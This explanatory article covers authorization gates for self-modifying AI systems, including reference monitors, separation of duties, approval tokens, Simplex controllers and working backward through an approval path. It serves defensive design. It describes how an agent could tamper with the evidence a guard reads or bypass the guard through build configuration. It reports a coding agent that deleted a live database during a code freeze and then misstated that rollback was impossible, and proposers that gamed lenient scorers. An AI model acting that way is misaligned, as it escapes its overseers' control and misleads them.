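# Independent authorization gates for changes to AI systems

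## What is an authorization gate for changes to an AI system?

An authorization gate is a checkpoint that a proposed change to an AI system must pass before it takes effect. One part of the system, usually the part that learns, proposes the change, and a separate part approves or refuses it. The design comes from computer security, where engineers have worked since the early 1970s on checkpoints that control what a program may read, write or run. It now matters to AI developers too, because some of their systems help modify themselves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate training data, store experience for reuse, revise their tools and workflows, and in some cases help improve the procedures that produce the next version.

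### A coding agent proposes a tool

For example, a company might use a language model as a coding agent to fix bugs in its software. The model runs inside a harness, which *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the software and configuration that govern a model's execution. The harness includes the loop that calls the model and the model's instructions, memory and tools. The company allows the agent to edit this harness, and after a few weeks the agent proposes a new test tool for itself. Running every test in the repository takes forty minutes, so the tool identifies the tests relevant to the lines that have just changed, runs only those, and returns "pass" or "fail". The agent submits the code with a request to add the tool to the list that the harness loads at the start of every job.

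The example is invented but realistic. Wei and colleagues describe a plugin that lets the coding agent Codex write tools while it works and keep them for later tasks. On a simulated office workload of similar spreadsheets, Codex wrote tools for looking up entries in batches and for summarizing. Tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3, but the task used 15.7% more tokens and took 54.9% longer. Savings began with the second task and reached 110,351 tokens after five. The two sets of figures are inconsistent for the first task, so these amounts are tentative, but they suggest that a self-made tool is worth making only if the system keeps it.

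Adding the test tool is a *transition*, a change from the system's current state to a new one. The agent is the *proposer*. The *guard* decides whether to accept the transition, and it could be a script, another model, a person, or some mixture of these. The *enforcement point* is where the change is made or blocked. In the example, it is a small release service, the only program that is supposed to hold a credential for writing to the tool list. The guard and the enforcement point together make up the gate. Without the enforcement point, the agent could ignore the guard's decision and write the file itself.

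The agent can draft and test many versions of the tool in a scratch folder before the gate applies, provided that the folder is properly isolated. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish keeping a candidate in an archive, which preserves it for further search, from adopting it, which means promoting it into the runtime that later tasks use. Gong and colleagues write the system's state at round t as S_t = (B_t, A_t, θ_t), where B_t is the computing substrate, A_t the stored artifacts such as memory, skills and tools, and θ_t the model's parameters. An updater generates candidate changes, a selection step picks one of them, Δ*, and a commit step produces the next state, S_{t+1} = F(S_t, Δ*). A gate belongs just before F. In this notation, Δ* need not be an improvement, and the same component can both generate and select changes.

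### What the agent can do and what it may do

A component's *authority* is the set of effects that the surrounding system will let it bring about. Its capability is what it is able to do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The reservation agent is perfectly able to read such a list. The airline withholds it so that a police request for passenger names goes to the right level of management. (Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "capability" for something else, an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to an object. AI researchers use it for ability.)

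The coding agent's capability and authority can change separately. If the company retrains the model and it becomes much better at writing deployment scripts, the agent is more capable but still has no authority to deploy without a deployment credential. The test tool could add authority while adding little capability. If it runs under the harness's own account, and that account can read the customer database, the agent gains a route to customer data. So the guard has to check what the tool can access as well as whether it works. The usual remedy is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which each program runs with only the privileges its job requires. The test tool needs only to read the repository and start tests.

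The distinction is not fully reliable. Saltzer and Schroeder report that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems all showed that users could write programs to reach information they were not authorized to access. Designers grant authority by accident, and a more capable agent is presumably more likely to find it.

### Approving an action and approving a change

Almost every part of such a system can be the object of a proposal.

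| Part of the system | A change the coding agent might propose |
|---|---|
| Weights | Retrain the model on its own successful repairs |
| Prompts | Drop the instruction to run the full test suite before finishing |
| Memory | Store a note that the payments team allows direct edits |
| Skills | Save a repair procedure for reuse |
| Tools | Add the new test tool |
| Harness code | Rewrite the loop that retries failed commands |
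| Thresholds | Lower the share of tests that must pass from 100% to 95% |
| Approval policy | Exempt test tools from review |

Memory belongs on this list because a stored note can work much like a permission. Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark, EAL-Bench, which examines how false memories of authorization can induce an agent to take unauthorized actions. Wei and colleagues count sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs among the functions of a harness, so a rule that "the agent may edit its harness," read literally, also lets the agent edit the approval policy. Their framework lets a candidate revise internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records that determine its result.

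Approving an action means approving one effect, such as running a particular command now. A single action can do great harm, such as deleting a database, but the approver can at least look at the command and its target. Approving a change to the harness means accepting consequences for jobs that nobody has assigned yet. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One gives an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other stores the workaround as a skill, earns a high score for the task, and reuses the skill in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn the shortcut. They also distinguish keeping one unsafe skill, which affects later tasks, from revising the procedure that admits skills so that it bypasses security checks. The revised procedure can affect many later updates.

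The test tool is an in-between case. It is officially just a tool, but if its selection rule leaves out the access control tests, any later bug fix can pass with an access control flaw in it.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force needed people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that commercial systems had no adequate defense against a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The panel wanted to limit each program to the references that an external authority had authorized for the program's user. Its central mechanism, the reference monitor, checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of permitted uses. Anderson required that the system always invoke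 the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. An authorization gate is a reference monitor that checks changes to the harness instead of references to data.

Suppose the release service controls the tool list, but the agent's ordinary account can also write to the folder that holds it, a route the gate doesn't check. The guard refuses the test tool, but the tool turns up in the next job anyway, perhaps only because a clean-up command copied the scratch folder across. Saltzer and Schroeder call the missing property *complete mediation*, a check on every access to every object. They extend it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they distrust schemes that save time by relying on an earlier check. A restore from backup can bring back a tool that the guard has since withdrawn, and a harness that stores the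 test tool's approval by name will load a later, different version. Anderson held that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. The backup script would then join the *trusted base*, the parts that must work correctly and stay unaltered for the gate's guarantee to hold.

A gate can also cover every route and still be open to alteration. If the guard's rules sit in a configuration file inside the repository, an ordinary-looking edit to that file can change them so that the guard later approves the tool. The problem is less obvious when the guard relies on test results to judge later changes. Once it has approved the test tool, some of its evidence comes from code the proposer wrote. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, concluded that if anyone can alter the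 mechanism, by program or by hand, nobody can certify the system.

The size limit exists because someone has to check that the other two properties hold. A guard consisting of 40,000 lines of harness code and a language model may work well, but no one could show that it works in every case or that the harness never skips it. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of his day, which had more than 100,000 instructions.

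Anderson's example of failure was a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the supervisor, which was in effect an extension of the user because it acted on the user's behalf. Most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended, so the register did not cover every reference. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into it several times, which Anderson took as sufficient evidence that it could not protect itself. The test tool is a fairly close parallel, since an approved tool that runs under the harness's account extends the agent in the same way.

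The analogy is limited because Anderson's monitor only looks up answers that someone has already entered in a list. Deciding whether a test tool is safe to keep requires judgment, and a guard that makes such judgments will probably be larger and harder to analyze than one that does lookups. One plausible arrangement keeps the enforcement point small by having it check only that a valid approval exists for that exact version of the tool, while something else does the judging. The monitor then guarantees that the decision is followed, but the quality of the decision still depends on who makes it.

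### Separation of duties

Saltzer and Schroeder call one of their design principles separation of privilege, and credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapons system that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

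Commercial practice had its own version, which David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney turned into a model for computers in 1987. Their paper comparing military and commercial security policy prompted a workshop that October, documented in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The University of Texas at Austin's lecture summary *The Clark-Wilson Model* sets out the rules. Each permission is a triple of a user, a procedure, and the set of protected data items on which that user may run that procedure. Only certified procedures may operate on protected data. The assignment of procedures to users must satisfy separation of duty, the system must log the procedures it runs, and a procedure that takes in unprotected data must turn it into valid protected data.

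In the coding example, the tool list is protected data and the agent's submitted code is unprotected input. The agent holds a triple for filing proposals. The release service holds the triple for installing an approved tool, and the agent must never acquire it. If the agent holds both, one error is enough for a flawed tool to be installed, because the misunderstanding that made the agent leave out the access-control tests will also lead it to approve the tool in review. The same happens if the company appoints a separate guard but stores the guard's credential where the agent can read it, because the agent can then use both triples.

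Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that two of these ideas, separation of privilege and least privilege, had become standard in security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is one practitioner's assessment from fourteen years ago. If it still holds, a company building a gate can copy established practices for dividing up approvals, but will find fewer examples of full coverage and small size, the two properties Anderson's monitor most needs.

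### Four controls for self-improving AI

Gong and colleagues propose similar controls for systems that modify themselves. They begin with *modification boundaries*, which define what a system may change and who may authorize a change to that scope. In their example, a coding agent may propose new skills but may not modify security tests or expand its own permissions. The test tool is a borderline case because it doesn't modify any security tests but does determine which of them run. Gong and colleagues also want provenance checks on the experience and generated material that enter persistent state, and they require boundaries that the affected components cannot override.

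*Pre-commit gating* keeps a candidate separate from the live system while someone assesses it, for instance in a sandboxed branch or in shadow execution, where the candidate runs alongside the live system without replacing it. The company could run the test tool alongside the full suite for a month and count the failures that only the full suite catches. It should also test the tool together with whatever depends on it, because a change that is safe on its own can introduce risks in combination. Gong and colleagues use "gating" more narrowly than it is used in "authorization gate", to mean a step that produces evidence for a decision but does not itself authorize deployment or wider permissions.

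A separate control, *independent verification and authorization*, keeps the authority to approve lasting updates apart from the ability to propose them. Its methods include held-out tests, isolated verification, restricted permissions and external control over the commit step. For changes to evaluators or update procedures, approval must also stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. This stricter rule would apply to exempting test tools from review, and arguably should apply to the test tool itself if the guard relies on its results.

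The last control, *lineage traceability and recovery*, applies after acceptance. It links each accepted update to its source, the evidence for it, the verifier, any change in permissions, and everything that later depended on it. If the company discovers after two months that the test tool skips access-control tests, deleting the tool does not repair the bug fixes it passed or any skills the agent derived from them. The company needs a record of what to quarantine and retest, and gaps in that record limit how far anyone can trust the repair.

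Gong and colleagues offer these four controls as principles and report no experiment measuring how well they work. They say the controls' effectiveness depends on the threat model and on boundaries that the system can enforce. The second condition is demanding. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to change the tool list doesn't meet it, because an agent with write credentials could still change the list. Withholding those credentials would enforce the boundary.

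### Reach and independence

Whether the gate protects the company from a bad test tool depends partly on whether the proposer can reach the *approval path*. This path includes anything that, if altered, could change the guard's decision or whether the system requests and follows that decision. Saltzer and Schroeder show that such a check can take many steps. To learn whether a user named O'Hara could ever get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access to it, then whether O'Hara can change the file's access rules, then whether O'Hara can change who may change those rules, and so on. For the coding agent, the search starts at the tool list and continues through the release service's credential, the guard's rules, and the test results that the guard reads.

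A guard can be completely out of the agent's reach and still not be independent, because it may approve a bad tool for the same reason that the agent proposed it. Gong and colleagues warn that using a different verifier does not ensure independence if the evaluators share systematic blind spots. For example, if the guard is a second copy of the model that wrote the test tool, and that model tends to overlook access-control tests, the guard's approval adds very little.

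## How does a guard decide on each proposed change?

Even a well-chosen guard is useless if the company installs something other than what the guard examined. Much of the work at a gate is therefore recording exactly what the agent proposes and checking that nothing relevant has changed by the time it takes effect. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on programs that run agents unattended, gives a short routine for this. The agent prepares an exact statement of what it intends to do, a person approves it, and the program rechecks it just before acting and keeps a receipt. With a few additions, the routine also covers the coding agent's test tool.

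### From proposal to commit

The agent must first specify the exact change. "Speed up testing" could describe hundreds of tools, so the agent submits the tool's full code, its place in the tool list, the permissions it will run with, and the conditions the proposal assumes, such as the current version of the list. The release service computes a hash of this package, a short string derived from its contents. Changing one character of the code changes the hash, and finding different contents with the same hash is practically impossible. Every later step refers to the hash instead of the tool's name.

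The guard can start with quick checks. UT Austin separates whether the system can read the request, whether the things it names exist, whether this agent may request this kind of change, and whether somebody has approved this exact change. A request to exempt test tools from review might be readable and name real files, but the guard would still refuse it because the agent may not request that kind of change. If the test tool passes these checks, the guard runs it in isolation on a copy of the repository, without a network connection or access to the release service's credential. The guard should run the tests itself, because a log supplied by the agent is part of the proposal being checked.

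The guard then treats anything short of explicit approval as a refusal. If the sandbox crashes or the reviewer is away, the tool is not added. A useful refusal includes the reason and the state the guard observed, so the agent can prepare a better proposal.

An approval should be narrow and short-lived. In the lecture's example, it contains the hash, the approver's authenticated identity, a fifteen-minute expiry, and a nonce, a random value the system accepts only once. Retries make single use harder to guarantee. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that a retried confirmation request must refer to the same human decision, or one click can create two authorizations. Its system, CapLease, keeps approvals and the number of uses left in durable storage.

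Immediately before installing the tool, the release service checks again. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists what to recheck before a merge or deployment: the hashes of the item under review and the policy, whether the authority behind the approval is still valid, whether the approval has not already been used, and whether the action and its resources are within scope. The recheck and the commit must form a single atomic operation, so that nothing else can happen between them. If anything has changed, the service stops and requests a new proposal.

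The last step is a log entry that the agent can't edit. It should record what the guard expected, what it rechecked and what happened, because an approved installation can still fail halfway. UT Austin's slides illustrate the need with an accident from July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database used by SaaStr, with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential still gave it access to the production system. Afterwards the only record was the agent's own account, in which it reported that rollback was impossible, although a restore in fact worked.

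### Why approval binds one effect to one state

Security engineers call the gap between checking something and acting on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They hand-labeled the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged, which makes a failure possible but does not show that one occurred.

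The most effective remedy tested was to merge the two calls into one tool, which cut the average gap in the messaging environment from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Combined with two other defenses, it reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence only from 12% to 8%. Speed would help an approval gate less, because someone may need a day to read the test tool's code, and the repository will keep changing in the meantime.

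The change can leave the approved action itself unchanged. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice payment that someone approves just before the company blocks the vendor. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a cloud system where another process alters network rules or shuts down the target machine after an action has received its safety certificate. The same could happen with the test tool. Suppose the guard approves it on Monday after confirming that it selects the access-control tests whenever it should. On Tuesday a developer moves those tests to a folder that the tool doesn't search. On Wednesday the release service installs the code that the guard approved, and the hash matches, but the reason for approving it no longer holds.

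Checking only the state fails in the opposite case, where the repository and the policy are as they were but someone has substituted a different tool. So the approval has to cover both. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, builds an approval token of this kind:

τ = MAC_k(canon(a) ‖ canon(π(z)) ‖ n)

Here a is the action, z is the state at the time of approval, and π picks out the parts of the state that matter for authorization. The function canon puts its input in a standard form, n is a nonce, and ‖ joins the pieces together. MAC_k is a code that only a holder of the secret key k can compute. At commit time the enforcement point recomputes the code from the current action and the current state, and stops the action from taking effect if the result differs.

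Shu tested this on 10,302 actions proposed by agents in AgentDojo. After approval, a separate program changed the circumstances, which left 5,899 actions valid and made 4,403 invalid. An early check alone let every invalid action through. Binding only the action let through 60.5% of them, and binding only the state let through 39.0%. Binding both blocked them all. All four versions allowed every valid action.

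The 100% and the 0% are nearly true by construction, because an early check can't detect later changes and the program mostly altered things that the token covers. On CONTINUITY, a harder test suite from other researchers, Shu's mechanism committed the invalid effect in 25% of 2,560 attacks, while CONTINUITY's own mechanism committed none. The suite includes attacks on properties that π leaves out, such as where data came from, and attacks through alternative routes, which are failures of complete mediation.

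Including too much in π can make the guard refuse valid changes. An earlier version of Shu's system refused valid actions because π included an internal identifier that another component sometimes regenerated without changing anyone's authority. For the test tool, π should probably include the layout of the test folders, the permissions of the harness account and the guard's current policy. If it included the whole repository, every unrelated commit would void the approval, and in a busy company the tool might never be added. Refusals also need measuring, because a guard that refuses everything stops all attacks but also blocks useful work. A learned approver that Shu trained for the same system ended up doing this, and the agent then completed about 35% of its tasks, compared with 81% without the approver.

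*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only two papers on check-to-use gaps. One was Lilienthal and Hong's, and the other found the same race in ten open-source browser agents.

### A working gate: the Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a complete gate in a system small enough for one person with a laptop and a cloud account. The system is a research agent for problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding smaller circuits, and it also proposes changes to its own harness. Ganesan divides it into a *genome*, which holds the prompts, tools, skills and stored lessons that the agent may change, and a *kernel*, which the agent can't write to. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

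Each proposer works for up to an hour in a fresh sandbox with a read-only root file system and, by default, no network. The sandbox contains the genome and the public part of the task. The kernel never mounts its own code, the official scorers, the hidden test data or any credentials there, so a proposer cannot reach the program that grades it. Scoring runs in a separate sandbox, and the kernel records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's report. The kernel also stores each verifier output under the verifier, solution, data split and software image that produced it. Ganesan added this to save time, but it also ties each result to that combination, since changing any of the four forces a new evaluation.

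Proposers exploited lenient scorers four times, even though the scorers were isolated from them. One proposer cut an arithmetic model's nominal parameter count from five to one by rewriting the other four parameters as constants in the code. Keeping the agent away from automatic tests doesn't ensure that the tests can catch this kind of exploit.

To change the system's genome, a language model called the meta agent proposes one limited edit, with the evidence for it and a prediction of what it will fix. The kernel rejects the edit before any grading if it touches a kernel path, changes even one byte of a kernel file, or alters more than 12 files. Otherwise, the kernel grades the edited system on three familiar tasks, including route planning and graph coloring, and on two held-out tasks. It accepts the edit if neither group's score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times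 the current version's.

The kernel holds any change with a gain above 0.3 for a person to review. A jump that large is presumably more likely to come from a broken test than from a better prompt. In the one reported grading, the existing version already scored 0.927 on the familiar tasks and 1.000 on the held-out ones. If 1 is the maximum, as it appears to be, no edit could have gained 0.3 on either group, so the rule could not have applied.

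That grading covered four lessons the system had drawn from its first 16 problem runs. They raised the familiar-task score to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but they made the system 2.02 times as expensive, so the gate refused them. With one run per task, the gain was within the noise. All of the discoveries Ganesan reports therefore came from the original genome, and the operator made the most consequential changes to the harness by hand. One refusal on cost shows that the gate follows its rules, but it is very little evidence of whether the gate would detect a harmful edit.

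The more ambitious test is *autonomous mode*, in which an agent chooses a research problem and also writes the evaluator for it. Outside this mode, a new evaluator does nothing until a person approves it. Autonomous mode replaces the person with three checks:

- **Calibration.** The kernel runs the evaluator on cases with known answers. It must reproduce the stated value of each valid solution and either reject the invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution.
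- **Adversarial audit.** A fresh agent confirms that the problem is still open and tries to build invalid solutions that the evaluator accepts. The kernel replays each attempt.
- **Blind recheck.** An agent that never sees the evaluator gets the problem statement and the final solution, writes its own checker, and reports a value for the kernel to compare.

Ganesan lists the calibration, the audit and the blind recheck as conditions for automatic approval, but according to the log of the first run, the system installed the evaluator after only the first two. The blind recheck had to come after the search because it examines what the search found. It therefore protects the final report, but only the calibration and the audit can block a new evaluator before it is used.

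In that first run, the agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and cited 215 codewords as the record, but the auditor found a public code with 223. The kernel sent the task back for repair. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a public code and announced it as a new record.

The second run had a worse flaw, and all three checks missed it. The goal was to find a network that sorts 31 inputs in fewer comparison steps than the record of 180. The agent wrote the scoring range backwards, so a poorer network with 186 steps scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The calibration tested whether the evaluator accepted the right objects and computed the right values, but not whether better objects got better scores. No proposer found a 179-step network, so the mistake did no damage. If one had, the system would have left it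 in storage and reported a worse network. Ganesan proposes checking during calibration that better networks score higher. That would catch this error, but the need to add the check suggests that machine checks replace a human reviewer only for mistakes someone thought to list.

### The Simplex architecture

The Infinity Machine can take an hour to grade an edit because nothing happens while it waits. A moving vehicle has to keep doing something while the guard decides, so control engineers pair the guard with a fallback. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) designed such a system so that engineers could introduce new control software while a plant is running, partly to save money, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*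 (1995) notes that downtime at a large industrial operation is often prohibitively expensive.

The Simplex architecture described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) has a high-performance controller that has not been shown to be safe, a simple safe controller that may do little more than stop the machine, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. The high-performance controller is the proposer and the monitor is the guard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same arrangement to learned controllers, which control the physical system only while the monitor's conditions hold. The safe controller is practical to verify because it doesn't need to match the learned controller's abilities.

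The monitor has to account for an action's effects beyond the next moment. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the *recoverable region* R as the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves while the safe controller is in charge. If taking action a in state s leads to state f(s, a), the monitor must reject a whenever f(s, a) is outside R.

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, and its safe controller brakes at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), or 400/10 = 40 m, so the car is currently recoverable with 5 m to spare. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. During that second the car would cover 20 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 m and reach 22 m/s, with 24 m left. A guard that only checked for a collision in the next state would approve. But stopping from 22 m/s takes 484/10 = 48.4 m, so even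 with full braking from then on, the car would hit the obstacle at about 15.6 m/s. The guard must refuse the proposal and let the safe controller brake.

Holding a steady speed for that second would also leave the car unable to stop in time, since it would then need 40 m and have 25 m. The guard can accept only proposals that brake at about 3.6 m/s² or harder.

The answer depends on how long the guard must wait before it can intervene again. If it decides every tenth of a second, it can safely allow the proposed acceleration for the first tenth of a second, which leaves 43.0 m for a stop that needs 40.8 m. It must refuse the next tenth, after which the car would need 41.6 m and have only 41.0 m. The answer also depends on whether the model is right. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car already needs 50 m to stop, so it could not stop in time even if the guard refused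 any acceleration.

### Shields, and controllers that keep learning

A related method, shielding, puts the guard between a reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error, and its environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) generates the shield automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. This doesn't require knowing how the learner works, but it does require at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. A shield can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it, or remove unsafe actions beforehand, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does at every training step. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *non-blocking* shield as one whose permitted actions always lead to a state with another permitted action, whatever the environment does within the model.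 This is close to the rule for the car, because a shield with no permitted action left cannot intervene.

Phan and colleagues let the learned controller retrain while the system runs. When it proposes an unrecoverable action, the safe controller takes over, and the learned one continues in shadow mode, where the system simulates its proposals without carrying them out. The training penalizes unrecoverable proposals. The learned controller regains control once the system is far enough from the point where another switch would be needed.

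In a test on a simulated rover crossing an obstacle field, the safe controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. The learned controller was then tested alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining increased the number of runs in which it reached the target from 865 to 970. It also reduced the number in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, which is still enough to justify keeping the monitor.

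A guard that silently corrects a proposer may also leave it permanently dependent on correction. In a balancing task, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers only on the safe actions that had replaced their bad ones. Once the protection was removed, those controllers made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers that had been penalized for their own bad proposals made none.

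Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, nevertheless use replacement. Their "student" learns on the real machine, and a verified "teacher" takes over for a set period when the system nears the edge of its safe region. The teacher's actions overwrite the student's unsafe ones in the stored experience the student learns from. The teacher runs continuously in parallel, because starting it only when needed could mean losing control of the machine. Cao and colleagues report experiments on a balancing system and a real four-legged robot. Their student also contains a fixed, physics-based part, so the failure Phan and colleagues observed may not occur in this system.

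In both designs, retraining changes the proposer but not the monitor's rule or the safe controller. If the training goes badly, the safe controller takes over more often and the machine gets less done, but the safety argument still holds. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a design that does not require the fallback controller to be verified in advance and relies on checks at run time instead.

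Some shields also learn. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) refines its estimates of unknown quantities during operation but keeps the safety condition fixed. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) enlarges the permitted region using one dataset and adopts the result only if it passes a certification test on another. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously and must balance safety against the exploration that supplies its data. An update that permits more actions loosens the gate's rules, so it calls for stricter approval than an ordinary change.

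### Checking that a way back remains

A software change can pass all its tests and still cause harm later, so the guard should also check whether the company could go back to the old version without losing work. Suppose the agent proposes a new format for its memory, and the new harness converts the old notes on first use. Everything works, but the old harness can't read the new format, so going back after a day's work would lose that day's notes. The guard should refuse the change until the proposal includes a way to convert notes back to the old format.

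No formula can tell a guard how hard a change to a harness will be to undo. The best substitute is probably to rehearse it by applying the change in the sandbox, running some jobs, rolling it back, and comparing the result with the original. The restore procedure must also work without the new component. A change needs a larger safety margin the longer it will run before anyone reviews it again.

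*Cordon* (2026), which treats an agent's work as a database-style transaction, writes a similar condition as a formula:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

A transaction may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, which cover the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy. Its external effects must still be waiting for release, and the system must be able to restore its local state. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) likewise holds irreversible effects back until commit. If the transaction aborts, it discards any unreleased effects and tries to compensate for reversible ones that have already reached the outside world.

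Rollback can fully undo only what the system still controls.

| Effect of a change | What rollback can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt, tool or harness code | Restore the previous version | Work done with the new version |
| New memory or retrained weights | Restore a saved copy | Anything derived from them and stored elsewhere |
| Unsent email or unpublished draft | Delete it | Nothing outside the system |
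| Altered cloud settings | Set them back with a new action | Whatever happened while they were wrong |
| Sent email, leaked data, completed payment | Nothing directly | The need for a correction or refund |
| Physical action | Nothing directly | The physical result |

The artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues studied in simulation is an example of the last row. If the controller gives too much insulin, it cannot counteract the dose, and the safe controller can only turn off the pump, so the guard has to refuse the dose beforehand. UT Austin requires stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo. Reversible local edits can go ahead automatically, emails and deployments need a person's approval of the exact effect, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. The Infinity Machine avoids most of the problem by not letting its agents publish anything, so its archive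 of old genomes covers nearly everything an edit could affect.

Few systems seem to support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It also describes how recovery can do harm. After a restart, an agent may repeat a payment or reuse a single-use approval. Restoring a backup made before the payment could have the same effect. The release service can safely roll back the tool list, but it must not roll back the record of used approvals and external effects.

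## How could a learning component reach its own approval path?

A guard can run correctly and still accept a bad tool if the agent can change what the guard relies on. The agent could also change the system so that nothing waits for the guard's decision. The company can check for both possibilities by working backward from the gate.

### Working backward from the decision

The search begins with the guard's decision and the enforcement point. Add everything that these read or run, then add whoever can write to any of it, and repeat with the new members until a round adds nothing. Mathematicians call a set built this way a closure, and here the closure is the approval path. If P_i is the set after i rounds, then

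P_{i+1} = P_i ∪ R(P_i) ∪ W(P_i ∪ R(P_i))

where R(X) contains everything that members of X read or run, and W(X) contains everyone who can write to a member of X. The search always ends because the system has a finite number of parts.

Suppose the release service is a job on the company's build runner, the machine that builds and deploys its software. The runner holds the deployment credential, and a configuration file determines which jobs it runs and what each job waits for. The agent can edit this file because it sometimes has to repair a broken build. It can also edit the test fixtures, the sample data on which a program called the evaluator runs its tests. The evaluator then writes a report, which the guard reads before it decides.

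The first round adds the runner's configuration, the guard (which writes the decision) and the agent (which can write the configuration). The second adds the test report and the guard's rules, along with the evaluator and the security team that maintains the rules. The third adds the fixtures and the evaluator's code, and it reaches the agent again, this time through the fixtures. So there are two chains:

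- **Evidence chain:** agent → fixtures → evaluator → report → guard → decision
- **Runner chain:** agent → configuration → build runner → deployment

The evidence chain can influence the guard's decision, so in Anderson's terms the gate is not tamper-proof. The runner chain can bypass that decision because the configuration determines whether the runner waits for it, which is a failure of complete mediation. Both can happen without bad intent. An agent tidying up old sample data may delete the one customer record that exposed an access-control flaw, and an agent speeding up a slow build may remove the step that waits for the guard.

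As with O'Hara's file, a component that can obtain permission to write has to be counted as able to write. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) describes this problem in Multics, an operating system where anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves access to everything beneath it. The report suggests a utility that lists every user who might gain access to a given file, which is a small version of the search above.

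The search also has to continue past the agent to whatever the agent reads, including bug reports from customers, because once the agent is on the path, its inputs are too. People outside the company might therefore have some influence over its gate.

### Removing the links

The company can now remove one link at a time and repeat the search.

| Link removed | Evidence chain | Runner chain |
|---|---|---|
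| Agent's write access to the fixtures | Broken | Open |
| Evaluator's use of those fixtures | Broken | Open |
| Guard's use of the evaluator's report | Broken only if the guard's new evidence doesn't depend on the fixtures | Open |
| Agent's write access to the configuration | Open | Broken |
| Runner's possession of the credential | Open | Broken if the new holder deploys only what the guard approves |
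| Agent's write access to both fixtures and configuration | Broken | Broken |

Cutting one link in each chain takes the agent off the approval path, but cutting only one link in total does not. For example, if the guard runs the tests itself instead of reading the report, the evidence chain gets shorter, but the guard now reads the fixtures directly. This protects it from a false report but not from altered sample data.

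The agent has good reason to edit fixtures, because new features often need new sample data. The company could let it edit a working copy while the evaluator uses the last approved version. Replacing the approved version would then be a separate transition. For the runner, the simplest fix is probably to move the credential to a small service that reads nothing the agent can edit.

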